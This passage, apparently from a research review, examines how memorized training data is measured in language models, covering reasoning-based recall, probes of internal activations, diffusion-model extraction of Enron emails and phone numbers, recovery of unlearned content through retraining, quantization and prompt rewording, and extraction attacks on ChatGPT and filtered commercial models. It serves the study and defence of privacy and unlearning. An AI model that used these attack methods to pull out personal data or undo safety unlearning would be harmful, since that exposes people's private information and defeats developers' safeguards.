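Many pages mention where Oasis first played, so a model that completes the sentence retains the fact but may not have memorized the Wikipedia article. The article's text in the prompt, about 100 words on average, might also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues selected facts that were hard to guess, and Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model tested, failed to encode 85% of them despite having the same text. But large models are better at guessing. Testing them on facts from after their training would show how often they can complete such sentences without having stored the answer.

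The benchmark also includes four-option multiple-choice versions, which removed the disadvantage of reversed questions. Nine of the 13 models did better on them than on questions in the original direction, and the other four did about equally well. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But a multiple-choice question lists the candidates, so a model could consider each band in turn and use what it learned in the forward direction, much as in the Bayes calculation. The distinction matters little to a tester, because the fact is in the weights either way. Luck matters more, because a model that guesses gets one question in four right. A correct choice is therefore good evidence only when the tester pools many questions or adds more wrong options.

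### Whether thinking retrieves or infers

In models trained for reasoning, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. Thinking makes the test more sensitive if it helps a model retrieve stored facts, but the model may instead work out the answer from other facts, in which case a correct answer is weak evidence that the fact itself is in the weights.

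Calderon and colleagues favour retrieval. Each of their questions involves a single fact, which leaves little to infer. Thinking also made the models' answers more consistent, which counts against the idea that it works by producing a wider range of guesses. And thinking recovered only 5–20% of the facts that the models had not encoded. They accept that inference could explain some of this low rate, because a model that lacks a fact will often lack the related facts it would need to infer it. The two processes can also work together. For example, a model might list several bands from Manchester while thinking, then use the stored fact to pick the right one.

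Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, likewise found that reasoning lets models reach answers to simple factual questions that are practically unreachable without it. They also found that when a model invents facts while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. Reasoning can therefore hide a fact as well as reveal one, so a tester should ask both with and without it.

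A test can miss stored content even with thinking turned on. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without an added instruction to think step by step, and found that by default they do not use their best reasoning to recall facts. Further reinforcement learning improved their recall.

Retrieval is easiest to distinguish from inference when nobody could infer the content. A model cannot work out a random account number by reasoning, so if it produces the number, even after a page of thinking, it must have stored it. Producing an email address that the model could construct from a name is much weaker evidence of storage.

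### Scoring answers from internal states

The tests described so far use only the model's text and probabilities. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's internal activations contain factual knowledge that its text and probabilities do not show. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions, each asking for a spouse, manufacturer, record label or author.

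For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the true answer if it was not among them. They then scored every distinct answer and measured knowledge as

K = number of (correct, incorrect) pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / total number of such pairs

A value of 1 means that every correct answer outranks every wrong one. The "external" scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The "internal" score came from a linear classifier applied to the model's activations after the question and answer. The researchers trained it on other facts, so it could not have learned the answers from its training.

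One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its designation with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a generation probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and "Volvo Buses", the answer in the database, never appeared in 1,000 samples. Two correct and four incorrect answers made eight correct-incorrect pairs. The correct answer scored higher in three of these pairs by generation probability, in five by the "True" score, and in all eight by the classifier.

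Across all the questions, the classifier's K was on average 40% higher than the best external score's. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because the "True" score worked well for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the classifier ranked it above every wrong one. This share fell to 7.2% when the correct answer also had to have a generation probability below 0.01.

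Some of these cases could be luck, since a random ranking will sometimes put the true answer first. All 1,000 answers were wrong in 56% of the questions, so random ranking would reach 9% only if those questions had about five distinct wrong answers each, and 1,000 samples probably produced far more. The classifier might also have picked up a difference in wording, because the added answers came from a database and the others came from the model. This is less likely because the classifier learned from the model's own right and wrong answers. Adding wrong names from the same database would test for this effect.

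Gekhman and colleagues define *hidden knowledge* as knowledge that an internal score captures better than any external one. They could try only three external scores. Calderon and colleagues suggest that another question might have brought out the same facts.

The study also shows that the classifier's accuracy depends on whether the right answer is among the candidates. When it chose among the 1,000 sampled answers, it was right for 23.7% of the questions, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding. When the researchers added the true answer to the list, it was right for 32.0%.

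### Text on both sides of a gap

An ordinary language model can use only the text before a missing passage while it generates. A *diffusion language model* starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order, using the text on both sides. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned one such model, LLaDA-8B, on 10,000 web and book texts and other documents from a public collection, with five passes over the data. They then showed it 50 tokens from each 100-token passage and had it fill in the other 50:

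| Tokens shown | Passages recovered exactly | Hidden tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 0.18% | 5.1% |
| Last 50 | 0.17% | 5.3% |
| First 25 and last 25 | 0.41% | 8.3% |
| Middle 50 | 0.12% | 8.1% |
| 50 at random | 0.37% | 56.2% |

Showing the model both ends of a passage more than doubled the number of exact recoveries compared with showing the usual prefix, using the same amount of text. In the last row, half the words are visible throughout the passage, and the model recovered 56% of the hidden tokens but hardly any whole passages. Many of the hidden words can be guessed from grammar and common phrases, so without the same test on unseen text, we can't tell how much of that 56% came from memory.

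The researchers got a much stronger result on the Enron emails by hiding only an email address or phone number and showing everything around it. LLaDA filled in 40.5% of the addresses exactly, up from 1.4% before fine-tuning on the emails, and 28.9% of the phone numbers, up from 0.3%. An attacker with a redacted copy of the training data would have the same surrounding text.

The model before fine-tuning is a useful control because it was given the same surrounding text. If that text had repeated the hidden number, for example in a quoted reply, the original model could have copied it too. But the fine-tuned model may have constructed some of the addresses from names, which could also have happened in the earlier study of reappearing Enron addresses. The phone numbers are better evidence of storage because they can't be worked out from names.

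The number of steps used to fill in the text also affects how much can be extracted. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) also fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on Enron emails and gave it the 100 tokens before each of 3,000 addresses. They counted an address as extractable if it had at least a 50% chance of appearing in 10,000 attempts. They found 9 extractable addresses when the model filled in the whole address in one step, and 179 when it filled in one token at a time. They prove that, for a fixed order, smaller steps never make exact recovery less likely, provided that seeing more of the correct text never makes the remaining tokens less likely. To avoid leaks, they also removed prompts that contained any other email address.

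In one study, diffusion models leaked less than ordinary ones. In a matched pair of models with 1.1 billion parameters each, the diffusion model leaked 16 addresses and the ordinary model 213. However, the test used only the text before each address, which suits an ordinary model. In Wang and Asokan's experiments, LLaDA recovered 16.3% of the addresses from the preceding text but 40.5% with text on both sides. Llama 2 7B recovered 35.9% by greedy decoding and 49.9% by ranking candidates. Which model recovers more depends on the query, so comparing them on prefixes alone cannot show which retains more.

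Bidirectional models can also be used to recover a user's question from the reply. After fine-tuning LLaDA on 10,000 pairs of prompts and responses, Wang and Asokan recovered 10.3% of the responses from the prompts and 3.4% of the prompts from the responses.

Text after the gap helps less in models that generate from left to right, even when they have trained with it. Developers often use *fill-in-the-middle* training, which moves a passage from the middle of a document to the end, so that the model sees the text from both sides before predicting it. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained two three-billion-parameter models on the same data, one with this method and one without. The data included book excerpts repeated between 1 and 128 times.

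The fill-in-the-middle model received 100 tokens of context, divided in different proportions between the text before and after a 32-token gap. The correct token was among the model's 40 most likely choices 85.5% of the time when all the context came before the gap, and 77.6% when it all came after. Replacing the text before the gap with an unrelated passage nearly eliminated the signs of memorization, while replacing the text after it reduced them less. A tester with limited context should therefore use the text before the gap, but one who has the whole document should supply both sides, since the complete context gave the best results.

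The training method also affected the results of the usual prefix test. Out of about 337,000 passages, 3,279 were extractable from the ordinary model and 2,230 from the fill-in-the-middle model. But the fill-in-the-middle model scored slightly higher on partial overlap, and it had more extractable passages among the most repeated excerpts. It was trained on each excerpt in many different arrangements, which seems to have spread its probability over more partial versions of the text.

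### Other documents before the prefix

Many deployed systems search for relevant documents and put them in the prompt before the user's text. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects extraction. They used versions of Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Falcon with seven or eight billion parameters, and about 49,400 passages from a web crawl that probably overlaps with the training data of all three models. They measured the probability of a 32-token suffix given its prefix alone, the prefix preceded by a related document, and the prefix preceded by an unrelated one. They counted a passage as exposed if this probability was above about 1 in 9 million.

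For Llama, the number of exposed passages was:

| Prefix length | Prefix alone | With related document | With unrelated document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 116 | 95 | 106 |
| 64 tokens | 384 | 387 | 384 |
| 128 tokens | 659 | 672 | 665 |

With the shortest prefix, adding a document reduced the total number of exposed passages, but this does not show that it protects against leaks, because a document can expose some passages while hiding others. The overlap that Satvaty and colleagues report between the groups implies that the related document hid 28 of the 116 passages and exposed 7 new ones. With 128-token prefixes, it hid 24 and exposed 37. Nearly all the changes involved passages close to the threshold, while those with high probabilities stayed exposed whatever came before them.

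A tester who ran the 32-token test both with and without the related document would have found 123 passages instead of 116. Using a 128-token prefix alone gave 659, so adding more of the original text helps much more than adding a related document. The model reproduced some passages only without the document, so a company cannot rely on its document search to prevent leaks, because anyone who can send the prefix alone will still get those passages.

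The format of the prompt had a larger effect than the documents did. Putting the prefix inside a chat message, so that the suffix had to come as the assistant's reply, sharply reduced measured memorization in all three models. The model had to predict the suffix after a marker that had never separated the two halves in the original text.

Some of the newly exposed passages are convincing evidence of memorization. Given a 32-token prefix from Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", Llama assigned the next lines a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Adding a document about words for someone who loves silence to the context raised this to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The document did not contain the lines, and the poem is so famous that it must have appeared many times in Llama's training data.

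Another published example is not evidence of memorization. In a forum post, someone asks why a game's "trainer", a cheating tool, has stopped working, then pastes the same message again. The prefix ends just after the second copy begins, so the whole suffix already appears in the prompt. Adding an unrelated document about a video game raised the suffix's probability in Falcon from about 10⁻⁹ to 0.4%, but the model could have copied the text without having seen the post in training. A tester can catch such cases by discarding any passage whose suffix appears in the prompt. For subtler hints, the tester needs controls that place the same kinds of documents before passages the model has never seen.

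## Recovering content after unlearning

When a test finds nothing in an ordinary model, it is often unclear whether the model ever stored the content. Unlearning experiments avoid this problem because researchers first confirm that a model can answer a question or continue a passage, then change the weights to try to remove that content, and test again. If the second test finds nothing, the change has either removed the content or suppressed it. If someone then recovers the content without supplying it again, the second test missed something the model still stored.

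### The main unlearning methods

*Gradient ascent* runs training in reverse, raising the model's loss on the content to be forgotten. On its own it soon damages the model's other abilities, so most versions combine it with ordinary training on other text. One of these, *gradient difference*, minimizes

L = −L(forget) + α × L(retain)

where a larger α gives more protection to what the model should keep. *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) also makes the unwanted text less likely but keeps the model closer to its original state. The *task vector* method trains a copy of the model further on the unwanted content, measures how the weights changed, and subtracts that change from the original weights.

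*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction when the model processes unwanted content and keeps them steady for other text. A developer can also train the model on wrong answers, such as 1949 for the founding year of the World Health Organization (it was 1948).

All these methods start from the trained weights and change them further. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) explains that a single linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same output as a memory that stores every training input. In that sense the layer never forgets an input, though access to it may be lost. Unlearning adds entries to this memory without deleting any. The old entries may still be unrecoverable, because the weights hold only the sum of all entries, and different entries can have the same sum. For example,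 a total of zero could come from 5 and −5 or from 8 and −8.

### Removal as zero information

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger define removal by considering what would have happened if a fact had been different. Let θ be the weights before unlearning, U(θ) the weights afterwards, and Y the correct answer to a question. The method has fully removed the answer if and only if

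I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose the World Health Organization had begun in 1949 and the training data had said so. After complete removal, the weights would be no different from those of a model trained on the true date, apart from random variation between training runs. The definition applies only to answers that are practically impossible to guess. A model with a basic grasp of history can rule out most years without having stored this one.

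Measuring this quantity directly would require training many models on altered versions of history. Deeb and Roger instead test whether the weights can be used to do better than guessing, which would be impossible if the weights held no information about the answer.

### Retraining on independent facts

Their test has four steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that give no clue to one another.
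2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Split the facts at random into two sets, T and V, and fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. Test the model on V.

Testing a model on facts independent of those in T, the set used for further training, answers the usual objection that the training may have taught the recovered content anew. Learning that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980, for example, gives no clue to the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain. If the model gives the right year after this training, the information must already have been in its weights. Training on T can help only by undoing whatever general change had suppressed both sets of facts.

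The result is the *recovery rate*:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after training on T

The original model gets the same training because practice with the question format can raise its score too.

Deeb and Roger used four datasets:

- **Years:** major events of the twentieth century and when they happened.
- **MMLU:** exam questions in broad subject categories with little shared information.
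- **WMDP-Deduped:** 785 questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity, filtered from 3,260 to remove overlap.
- **Random Birthdays:** invented names with random birth years, which the model learned by fine-tuning.

The researchers divided each dataset into five splits of 157 questions each, trained on four (628 questions) and tested on the fifth. The main model was Llama 3 8B, and the unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions with four options. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on other questions fell by no more than 5%.

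The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods on all three datasets of pretrained facts. On Years, the unlearned dates remained largely recoverable even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other questions to 25%.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing among four options already scores 25%. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%. That is 45.4 of the original 55 points above guessing, or about 83%.

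To check that T and V were independent, Deeb and Roger also took a model that had never been trained on the birthdays and trained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, not far above guessing, and choosing the best of several learning rates and training lengths would raise that figure. There is no comparable check for the pretrained facts, since any large model has already been trained on them. Their independence depends on how the researchers chose and filtered the questions.

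Deeb and Roger also ran an experiment that comes close to measuring the test's sensitivity. They trained only the first half of the model's layers on the birthdays, until accuracy reached 98%. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half, so the information was certainly still in the weights. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on those the model was supposed to keep. Retraining on T brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83%. The test can therefore detect most of the remaining content, at least when it is hidden in this way.

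### Facts added by fine-tuning

When the whole model had learned the birthdays by fine-tuning, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate of 35% is little better than the 31.2% for a model that had never seen the birthdays. These two methods may therefore have removed most of the information, or suppressed it in a way that training on T could not undo.

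Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* also found a difference between pretraining and fine-tuning in the small model Pythia-70M. A classifier trained to recognize passages memorized in pretraining scored no better than chance, at nearly every layer, on a string added by fine-tuning. Researchers often test unlearning on invented facts added by fine-tuning, because they then know exactly what the model learned. Success on such facts may be weak evidence that unlearning works on facts learned in pretraining.

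The birthday result also depended on a small detail of the dataset. An early version contained a few repeated names with different birth years, and with that version retraining did recover the information. After the duplicates were removed, it no longer did, even though conflicting dates for one person should not help anyone guess another person's.

### Recovery by changing only the prompt

Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights, so a sceptic could say that it tests a different model. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, left the weights alone, used greedy decoding and changed only the prompt. They first looked for the words in each question that mattered most to the original model. For a question x, an answer y and a word xᵢ, they computed

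C(xᵢ, y) = LP(x, y) − LP(x without xᵢ, y)

where LP is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. They then added an instruction such as "Your answer should focus on" to the question, followed by some of the words with the highest values. These words came from the question, so the instruction did not give away the answer.

They tested six unlearning methods and compared this approach with drawing repeated samples from the unlearned model. The average share of forgotten answers recovered was:

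| Content | Repeated sampling | Emphasized words |
|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 33.8% | 51.2% |
| Harry Potter books | 15.3% | 30.7% |
| Biosecurity questions | 31.3% | 54.4% |

Some of these recoveries may be luck, because the researchers tried several combinations of words for each question. The biosecurity questions are multiple-choice, and three random guesses among four options would include the right one 58% of the time. The news results are more convincing because the answers are details that are harder to guess, such as the amount of data a hacker stole. Running the same prompts on a model that had never seen the articles would show how many of these answers a model can guess.

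### Questions that need several facts

An unlearned model may fail to give Tom Cruise's nationality but still name the continent his country is in. Answering such a *multi-hop* question requires linking several facts. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, built questions with six logical structures and tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each type of question, they measured

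forget quality = 1 − accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before

Some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Method | Direct question | Chain of facts | Elimination | Reasoning back from a false consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0% | 82.8% | 33.3% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 71.9% | 60.6% | 31.4% | 26.8% |
| Task vector | 59.0% | 63.5% | 34.9% | 27.6% |
| Attention shifting | 5.8% | −16.3% | 71.0% | −43.9% |

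An elimination question rules out some possible answers and asks for the remaining one. Attention shifting reduces the model's attention to important words in the unwanted text. The negative values mean that accuracy rose after unlearning. A tester who used only direct questions would conclude that NPO removed 72% of the model's accuracy, but the figure was near 30% on other questions. No type of question was consistently the hardest to suppress. Gradient ascent, for example, suppressed answers to chains more than answers to direct questions.

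Lower forget quality doesn't always mean that more knowledge survived, because some questions are easier to guess. Continents, for example, are easier to guess than countries. Or suppose an elimination question leaves two plausible answers, and the original model is right 90% of the time. A model that had completely lost the fact would still be right half the time by guessing, so the highest possible forget quality would be 44%.

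Qian and colleagues also tried to recover the answers that unlearning had suppressed, using sampling, emphasizing words as Zhang and colleagues did, and *quantization*, which rounds each weight to a coarser value to save memory. If unlearning has moved a weight by less than the rounding step, the weight can round to the same value as it would have in the original model. After gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, quantization recovered 85.7% of the direct answers and 88.5% of the multi-hop ones. Like the random noise that recovered passages in Pythia, rounding adds no information about the facts.

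Across all models, unlearning methods and recovery methods, the recovery rate was higher for multi-hop questions than for direct ones in 40 of 54 comparisons, lower in 12 and equal in two. Some unlearning methods resisted recovery well. PALU, which flattens the model's predictions at the start of an answer, kept recovery by quantization on the Llama model to 4.0% for direct questions and 12.9% for multi-hop ones. It also halved that model's score on a set of reasoning tasks.

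### Why unrelated text can bring facts back

*Relearning* means fine-tuning an unlearned model and checking whether the content returns. It is called *benign* when the new training data does not contain that content. On BLUR, an earlier benchmark, benign relearning worked best with text on the same topic as the unlearned content. But BLUR's topical datasets were often larger, so training on them ran for more steps. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the best result at any point in training. Most of the advantage of topical text disappeared. After a model unlearned Harry Potter trivia, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

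Yoon and colleagues suspected that sentence form mattered more than topic in recovering unlearned content. They took a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on all of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and made it unlearn ten of the authors. They then tried to recover those authors' full names with two kinds of training data. The topical set asked other questions about the same ten authors. The same-form set asked for the full names of different authors, in wording close to that of the target questions. The same-form set had an average similarity to the target questions of 0.4513, compared with 0.2349 for the topical set, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical) based on the number of edits needed to turn one sentence into another.

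After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the topical set recovered no names, while training on the same-form set recovered some within a few steps. Two other unlearning methods gave similar results. None of the target names appeared in the same-form set, so the model must have either stored the recovered names or guessed them. It might guess part of the name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti from his birthplace, Kuwait City, but guessing is unlikely to explain a complete match. TOFU also shows that facts added by fine-tuning can survive unlearning, despite the birthday result.

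However, the comparison between topic and form is flawed because the topical set may have failed partly due to its word order. The published example from that set gives the author's name before the birthplace, while the target question gives the birthplace and asks for the name. Berglund and colleagues found that models often fail to learn a fact in the reverse direction.

Yoon and colleagues also found that unlearning raised the loss more on stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" than on the names themselves. Training on text about other authors restored the phrase, and the model could then produce the name. This may also explain why training on T works so well, since its questions have the same format as those in V.

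They then rewrote the target questions in many different forms before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning, relearning on the same-form set no longer recovered any names. Names and stock phrases were now suppressed about equally, which suggests unlearning worked better. But the relearning data also no longer resembled the text used for unlearning (similarity fell to 0.2241), so the attack may have become weaker. Relearning on the new question forms, with other authors' names, would be a fairer test.

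### Traces that can be read in the weights

Researchers usually have to infer from a large language model's behaviour whether it still stores a fact after unlearning. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks small enough to inspect directly. They trained the networks to recognize whether an input satisfied at least one of several clauses, such as "x₆, x₁₀, x₁₁ and x₁₅ are all true". The first-layer weights show which variables belong together, so a researcher can read the clauses from them.

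The researchers made each network stop recognizing one clause, then retrained it until it detected that clause at least 80% of the time, or for at most 60 passes over the data. They also measured how far unlearning had turned the relevant weights from their original direction, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means no resemblance:

| Method | Change in weights | Passes to recover, target clause only | Passes, other clauses only | Passes, all clauses |
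|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 37 (54% of runs failed) | 9 |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 14 (17% failed) | 10 |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | never | never |

After gradient ascent, the networks no longer detected the clause, even though the weights that encoded it had hardly changed. Training on other clauses, which shared no variables with the target, often restored detection. The weights moved back almost exactly along the line on which unlearning had moved them, so random drift is a poor explanation for these recoveries.

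In *distillation*, a student network learns to imitate the original. Here, the student was trained only on data without the target clause. It formed a new arrangement of weights and showed no sign of holding the clause. The student also provides a baseline for relearning, since the number of steps a model needs to relearn something means little unless we know how many a model that never had it would need. The student took 17 passes to learn the clause from direct examples, while the networks that had only suppressed it took 7 and 10.

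The student's failure to learn from all the clauses together is harder to interpret, because that data included the target clause. The student may have had trouble fitting a new clause into its existing arrangement. Retraining can therefore fail because a network is hard to teach, not only because the content is absent.

### Image models that resist recovery

Some of the best evidence for deep removal comes from image generators. Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, tested versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 whose developers had tried to remove nudity. They fine-tuned a small added set of weights on a few images of the removed concept, expanded into a larger training set. They then counted how many test prompts produced nudity, both with ordinary prompts and with adversarial ones designed to get around the unlearning. The original model produced it for all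 of them:

| Unlearning method | Ordinary prompts, before recovery | Ordinary prompts, after | Adversarial prompts, before | Adversarial prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20% | 68% | 73% | 92% |
| MACE | 9% | 25% | 69% | 79% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 7% | 2% | 47% |
| SH | 0% | 0% | 6% | 9% |

Polowczyk and colleagues suggest that some methods only hide a concept, while others replace it with something else, which makes it harder to recover. The SH result is evidence for this, since even training on images of the concept had almost no effect. But EraseDiff and SH badly damaged the models. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the original model scored 17, EraseDiff 233 and SH 129. A model that can barely draw anything will fail to draw the removed concept even if it retains some trace of it.

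The recovery method also supplied the concept, so the model could have learned it anew rather than recovered it. To tell which happened, the researchers would need to use the same images to train a model that had never been trained on nudity. The choice of test also strongly affected the result for EraseDiff. After recovery training, ordinary prompts brought out only 7% of the behaviour, while adversarial prompts brought out 47%.

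### The claim to have erased an internal signature

A May 2026 version of *Probe-Geometry Alignment* claimed that its method could surgically remove a model's internal signature of memorization, because classifiers trained to find the signature did worse than chance. A later version withdraws that interpretation. In Pythia-70M, the classifier put every test passage in the wrong class. Reversing its answers would make them all correct, so the later version concludes that the method had reversed the signal without removing it.

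The reversal could also be a side effect of the test. The researchers left out one pair (a memorized passage and its control) at a time and trained the classifier on the rest. The unlearning method had pushed the differences within pairs towards zero. Suppose that, on some measure, three pairs have differences of 3, −1 and −2, which average zero. Leaving out the 3 gives the others an average of −1.5, and leaving out either negative difference gives a positive average. A classifier that follows the average of the remaining pairs will be wrong every time, even if the memorized passages have nothing in common. Reversing its answers would then not help with a new passage.

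The sample also included only seven memorized passages. When the researchers shuffled the labels and allowed reversed answers, the best accuracy across layers reached 0.929 in about one trial in twenty. The Pythia-70M results therefore support neither the original claim of erasure nor a confident claim that the signature survived. A more informative test would run the classifier on memorized passages that the unlearning method had never used.

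Even a surviving signature would show that a model had memorized a passage, but not what the passage said. Erasing the signature also does not necessarily remove the text. When the researchers removed the signature's direction from the activations at one layer, the signal there largely disappeared, but the model still recited the passages.

### Comparison with a model that never had the content

The right comparison for an unlearned model is one trained in the same way on the same data, but without the content. Applying the same recovery procedure to both gives

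excess recovery = accuracy of the unlearned model − accuracy of the retrained model

Comparison with the retrained model accounts for every way to produce a right answer without stored content, including lucky guesses, general knowledge and anything the recovery procedure teaches. It also accounts for damage from unlearning, since an unlearned model that relearns slowly only because it is damaged will be slower than an undamaged retrained model.

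Unlearning should aim for chance accuracy rather than zero, because a model that no longer contains the answer to a four-option question should still be right about a quarter of the time. If training on wrong answers taught a model to always give the correct option the lowest probability, it would score zero on an ordinary test, but anyone could recover the answer by picking the least likely option. The mutual information between the model's outputs and the correct answers would be as high as if the model had always answered correctly.

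Matching the retrained model's output is not enough either. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* includes an experiment with a small network that had memorized nine strings. The researchers trained it to imitate a *clean teacher*, a network of the same design that had never learned fixed versions of those strings. The probability of producing the memorized strings fell from 0.978 to 0.000026, and the two networks predicted other text about equally well. But a classifier could still pick out the formerly memorized prompts with 0.922 accuracy, compared with at most 0.661 in the teacher. The student network started from the weights that stored the strings, which may be why it kept a trace that Kodama and colleagues did not find in their distilled networks.

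Formal definitions of unlearning also use the retrained model as their standard. But retraining a large language model from scratch for every deletion request would cost far too much, which is why people want unlearning, so researchers run the comparison on small models or on invented facts, such as the birthdays Deeb and Roger used.

### When recovery fails

A recovery experiment gives a lower bound on the information left in the weights. If the four options are equally likely beforehand, a complete answer contains 2 bits. *Fano's inequality*, a standard result in information theory, then gives

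I ≥ 2 − H(e) − e × log₂ 3

where e is the error rate after the attack and H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). In the experiment with the frozen layers, an accuracy of 83% implies that the weights held at least 1.07 bits about each birthday on average. At 25% accuracy, the bound is zero. That result is consistent with complete removal, but also with a model that stores all 2 bits in a form the attack cannot reach.

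Deeb and Roger's definition requires that no attack succeeds, but their experiments use one kind of attack with a limited range of settings. They write only that the mutual information is "probably low" when accuracy is close to chance. Training on the facts in T restores those in V only if the same change suppressed both sets. They expect that if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining might recover nothing even though every fact was still in the weights.

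## Aligned and commercial models

Most people use language models through commercial products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The developers have trained these models to hold conversations and refuse some requests, and have added software that checks inputs and outputs. As Lemley and Cooper point out, such a system may never show users a text that its model has memorized. An extraction test on a commercial product therefore measures the model and its safeguards together, and a low score may come from either.

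### Why commercial systems give low readings

*Alignment* here means further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, answer helpfully and decline certain requests. Given the opening of a novel, an aligned model may summarize it, comment on it or refuse, instead of continuing the text. Refusals only partly explain why tests detect less memorization in aligned models. In the experiments that placed documents before a prefix, putting the prefix inside a chat message was enough to sharply reduce measured memorization.

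Output filters act after the model has generated text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), a study of copyrighted books, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice that named the matching book. A simple count scores this reply as zero, the same as a reply that looks nothing like the book. But the filter reacted to a match, so the block is evidence that the model can produce some of the text, and testers should report blocked replies separately.

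Outsiders also usually see only the text a commercial model produces, not the probabilities the model assigns to it. They need thousands of replies to detect a passage with a 0.1% chance of appearing, while someone with the weights can calculate that chance in a single run.

Developers usually keep their training data secret too, so an outsider can't easily confirm that an output is a copy. Early studies missed a great deal of memorization for this reason. A 2021 study of GPT-2 led by Nicholas Carlini confirmed about 600 memorized sequences through manual web searches. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) ran the same attack on nine open models and searched the published training data automatically. Each model produced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token sequences from its training data. They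 concluded that the older attack had worked much better than its inventors could verify.

Commercial systems can also produce false hits, because a chatbot that searches the web may quote an article that its model has never stored. A test of what the weights store has to run with web search turned off.

### ChatGPT in 2023

When Nasr and colleagues first tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model they studied as ChatGPT, it seemed to have memorized almost nothing and to produce training text 50 times less often than any earlier model. Because OpenAI had not published the training data, the researchers searched for the model's output in nine terabytes of public web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They chose that length after comparing recent news articles with an older dataset. The longest overlap, apart from quotations, was 25 tokens, which they doubled to be safe.

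They then found an unusual kind of prompt that made the model drop its conversational style and produce text resembling ordinary web pages. With this prompt, the model produced training text 150 times as often as under earlier attacks. The researchers recovered more than ten thousand training examples for about $200, and they estimated that further queries would yield over ten times as many.

Testers rarely have a set of passages that a commercial model definitely retained, as these examples were. When the researchers prompted ChatGPT with the openings in the ordinary way, it usually failed to produce the rest. A related OpenAI model, designed to complete text rather than chat, finished 75% of the same passages. ChatGPT's own earlier output proves that it had stored them, so ordinary prompting missed most of what was there. The second model's success does not by itself prove what ChatGPT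 stored, because the two models have different weights.

The researchers told OpenAI about the attack in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried. This is weak evidence that the other models had memorized less, because the attack exploited a weakness specific to one model.

### Copyrighted books after fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues tested whether newer commercial models store more text from copyrighted books than ordinary prompts reveal. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, and 81 books by 47 contemporary authors. They fine-tuned each model on a writing task that did not include the tested books, then asked it to write passages based on plot descriptions.

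For each passage, they drew 100 outputs and looked for *matches*, which are runs of at least five consecutive words that appear both in an output and anywhere in the book. They discarded any part of a match that repeated a phrase from the prompt. They then computed

coverage = words of the book that fall inside at least one match / all words in the book

A coverage of 40% means that the matches from all the outputs together account for 40% of the book, though each output might contain only a few words of it.

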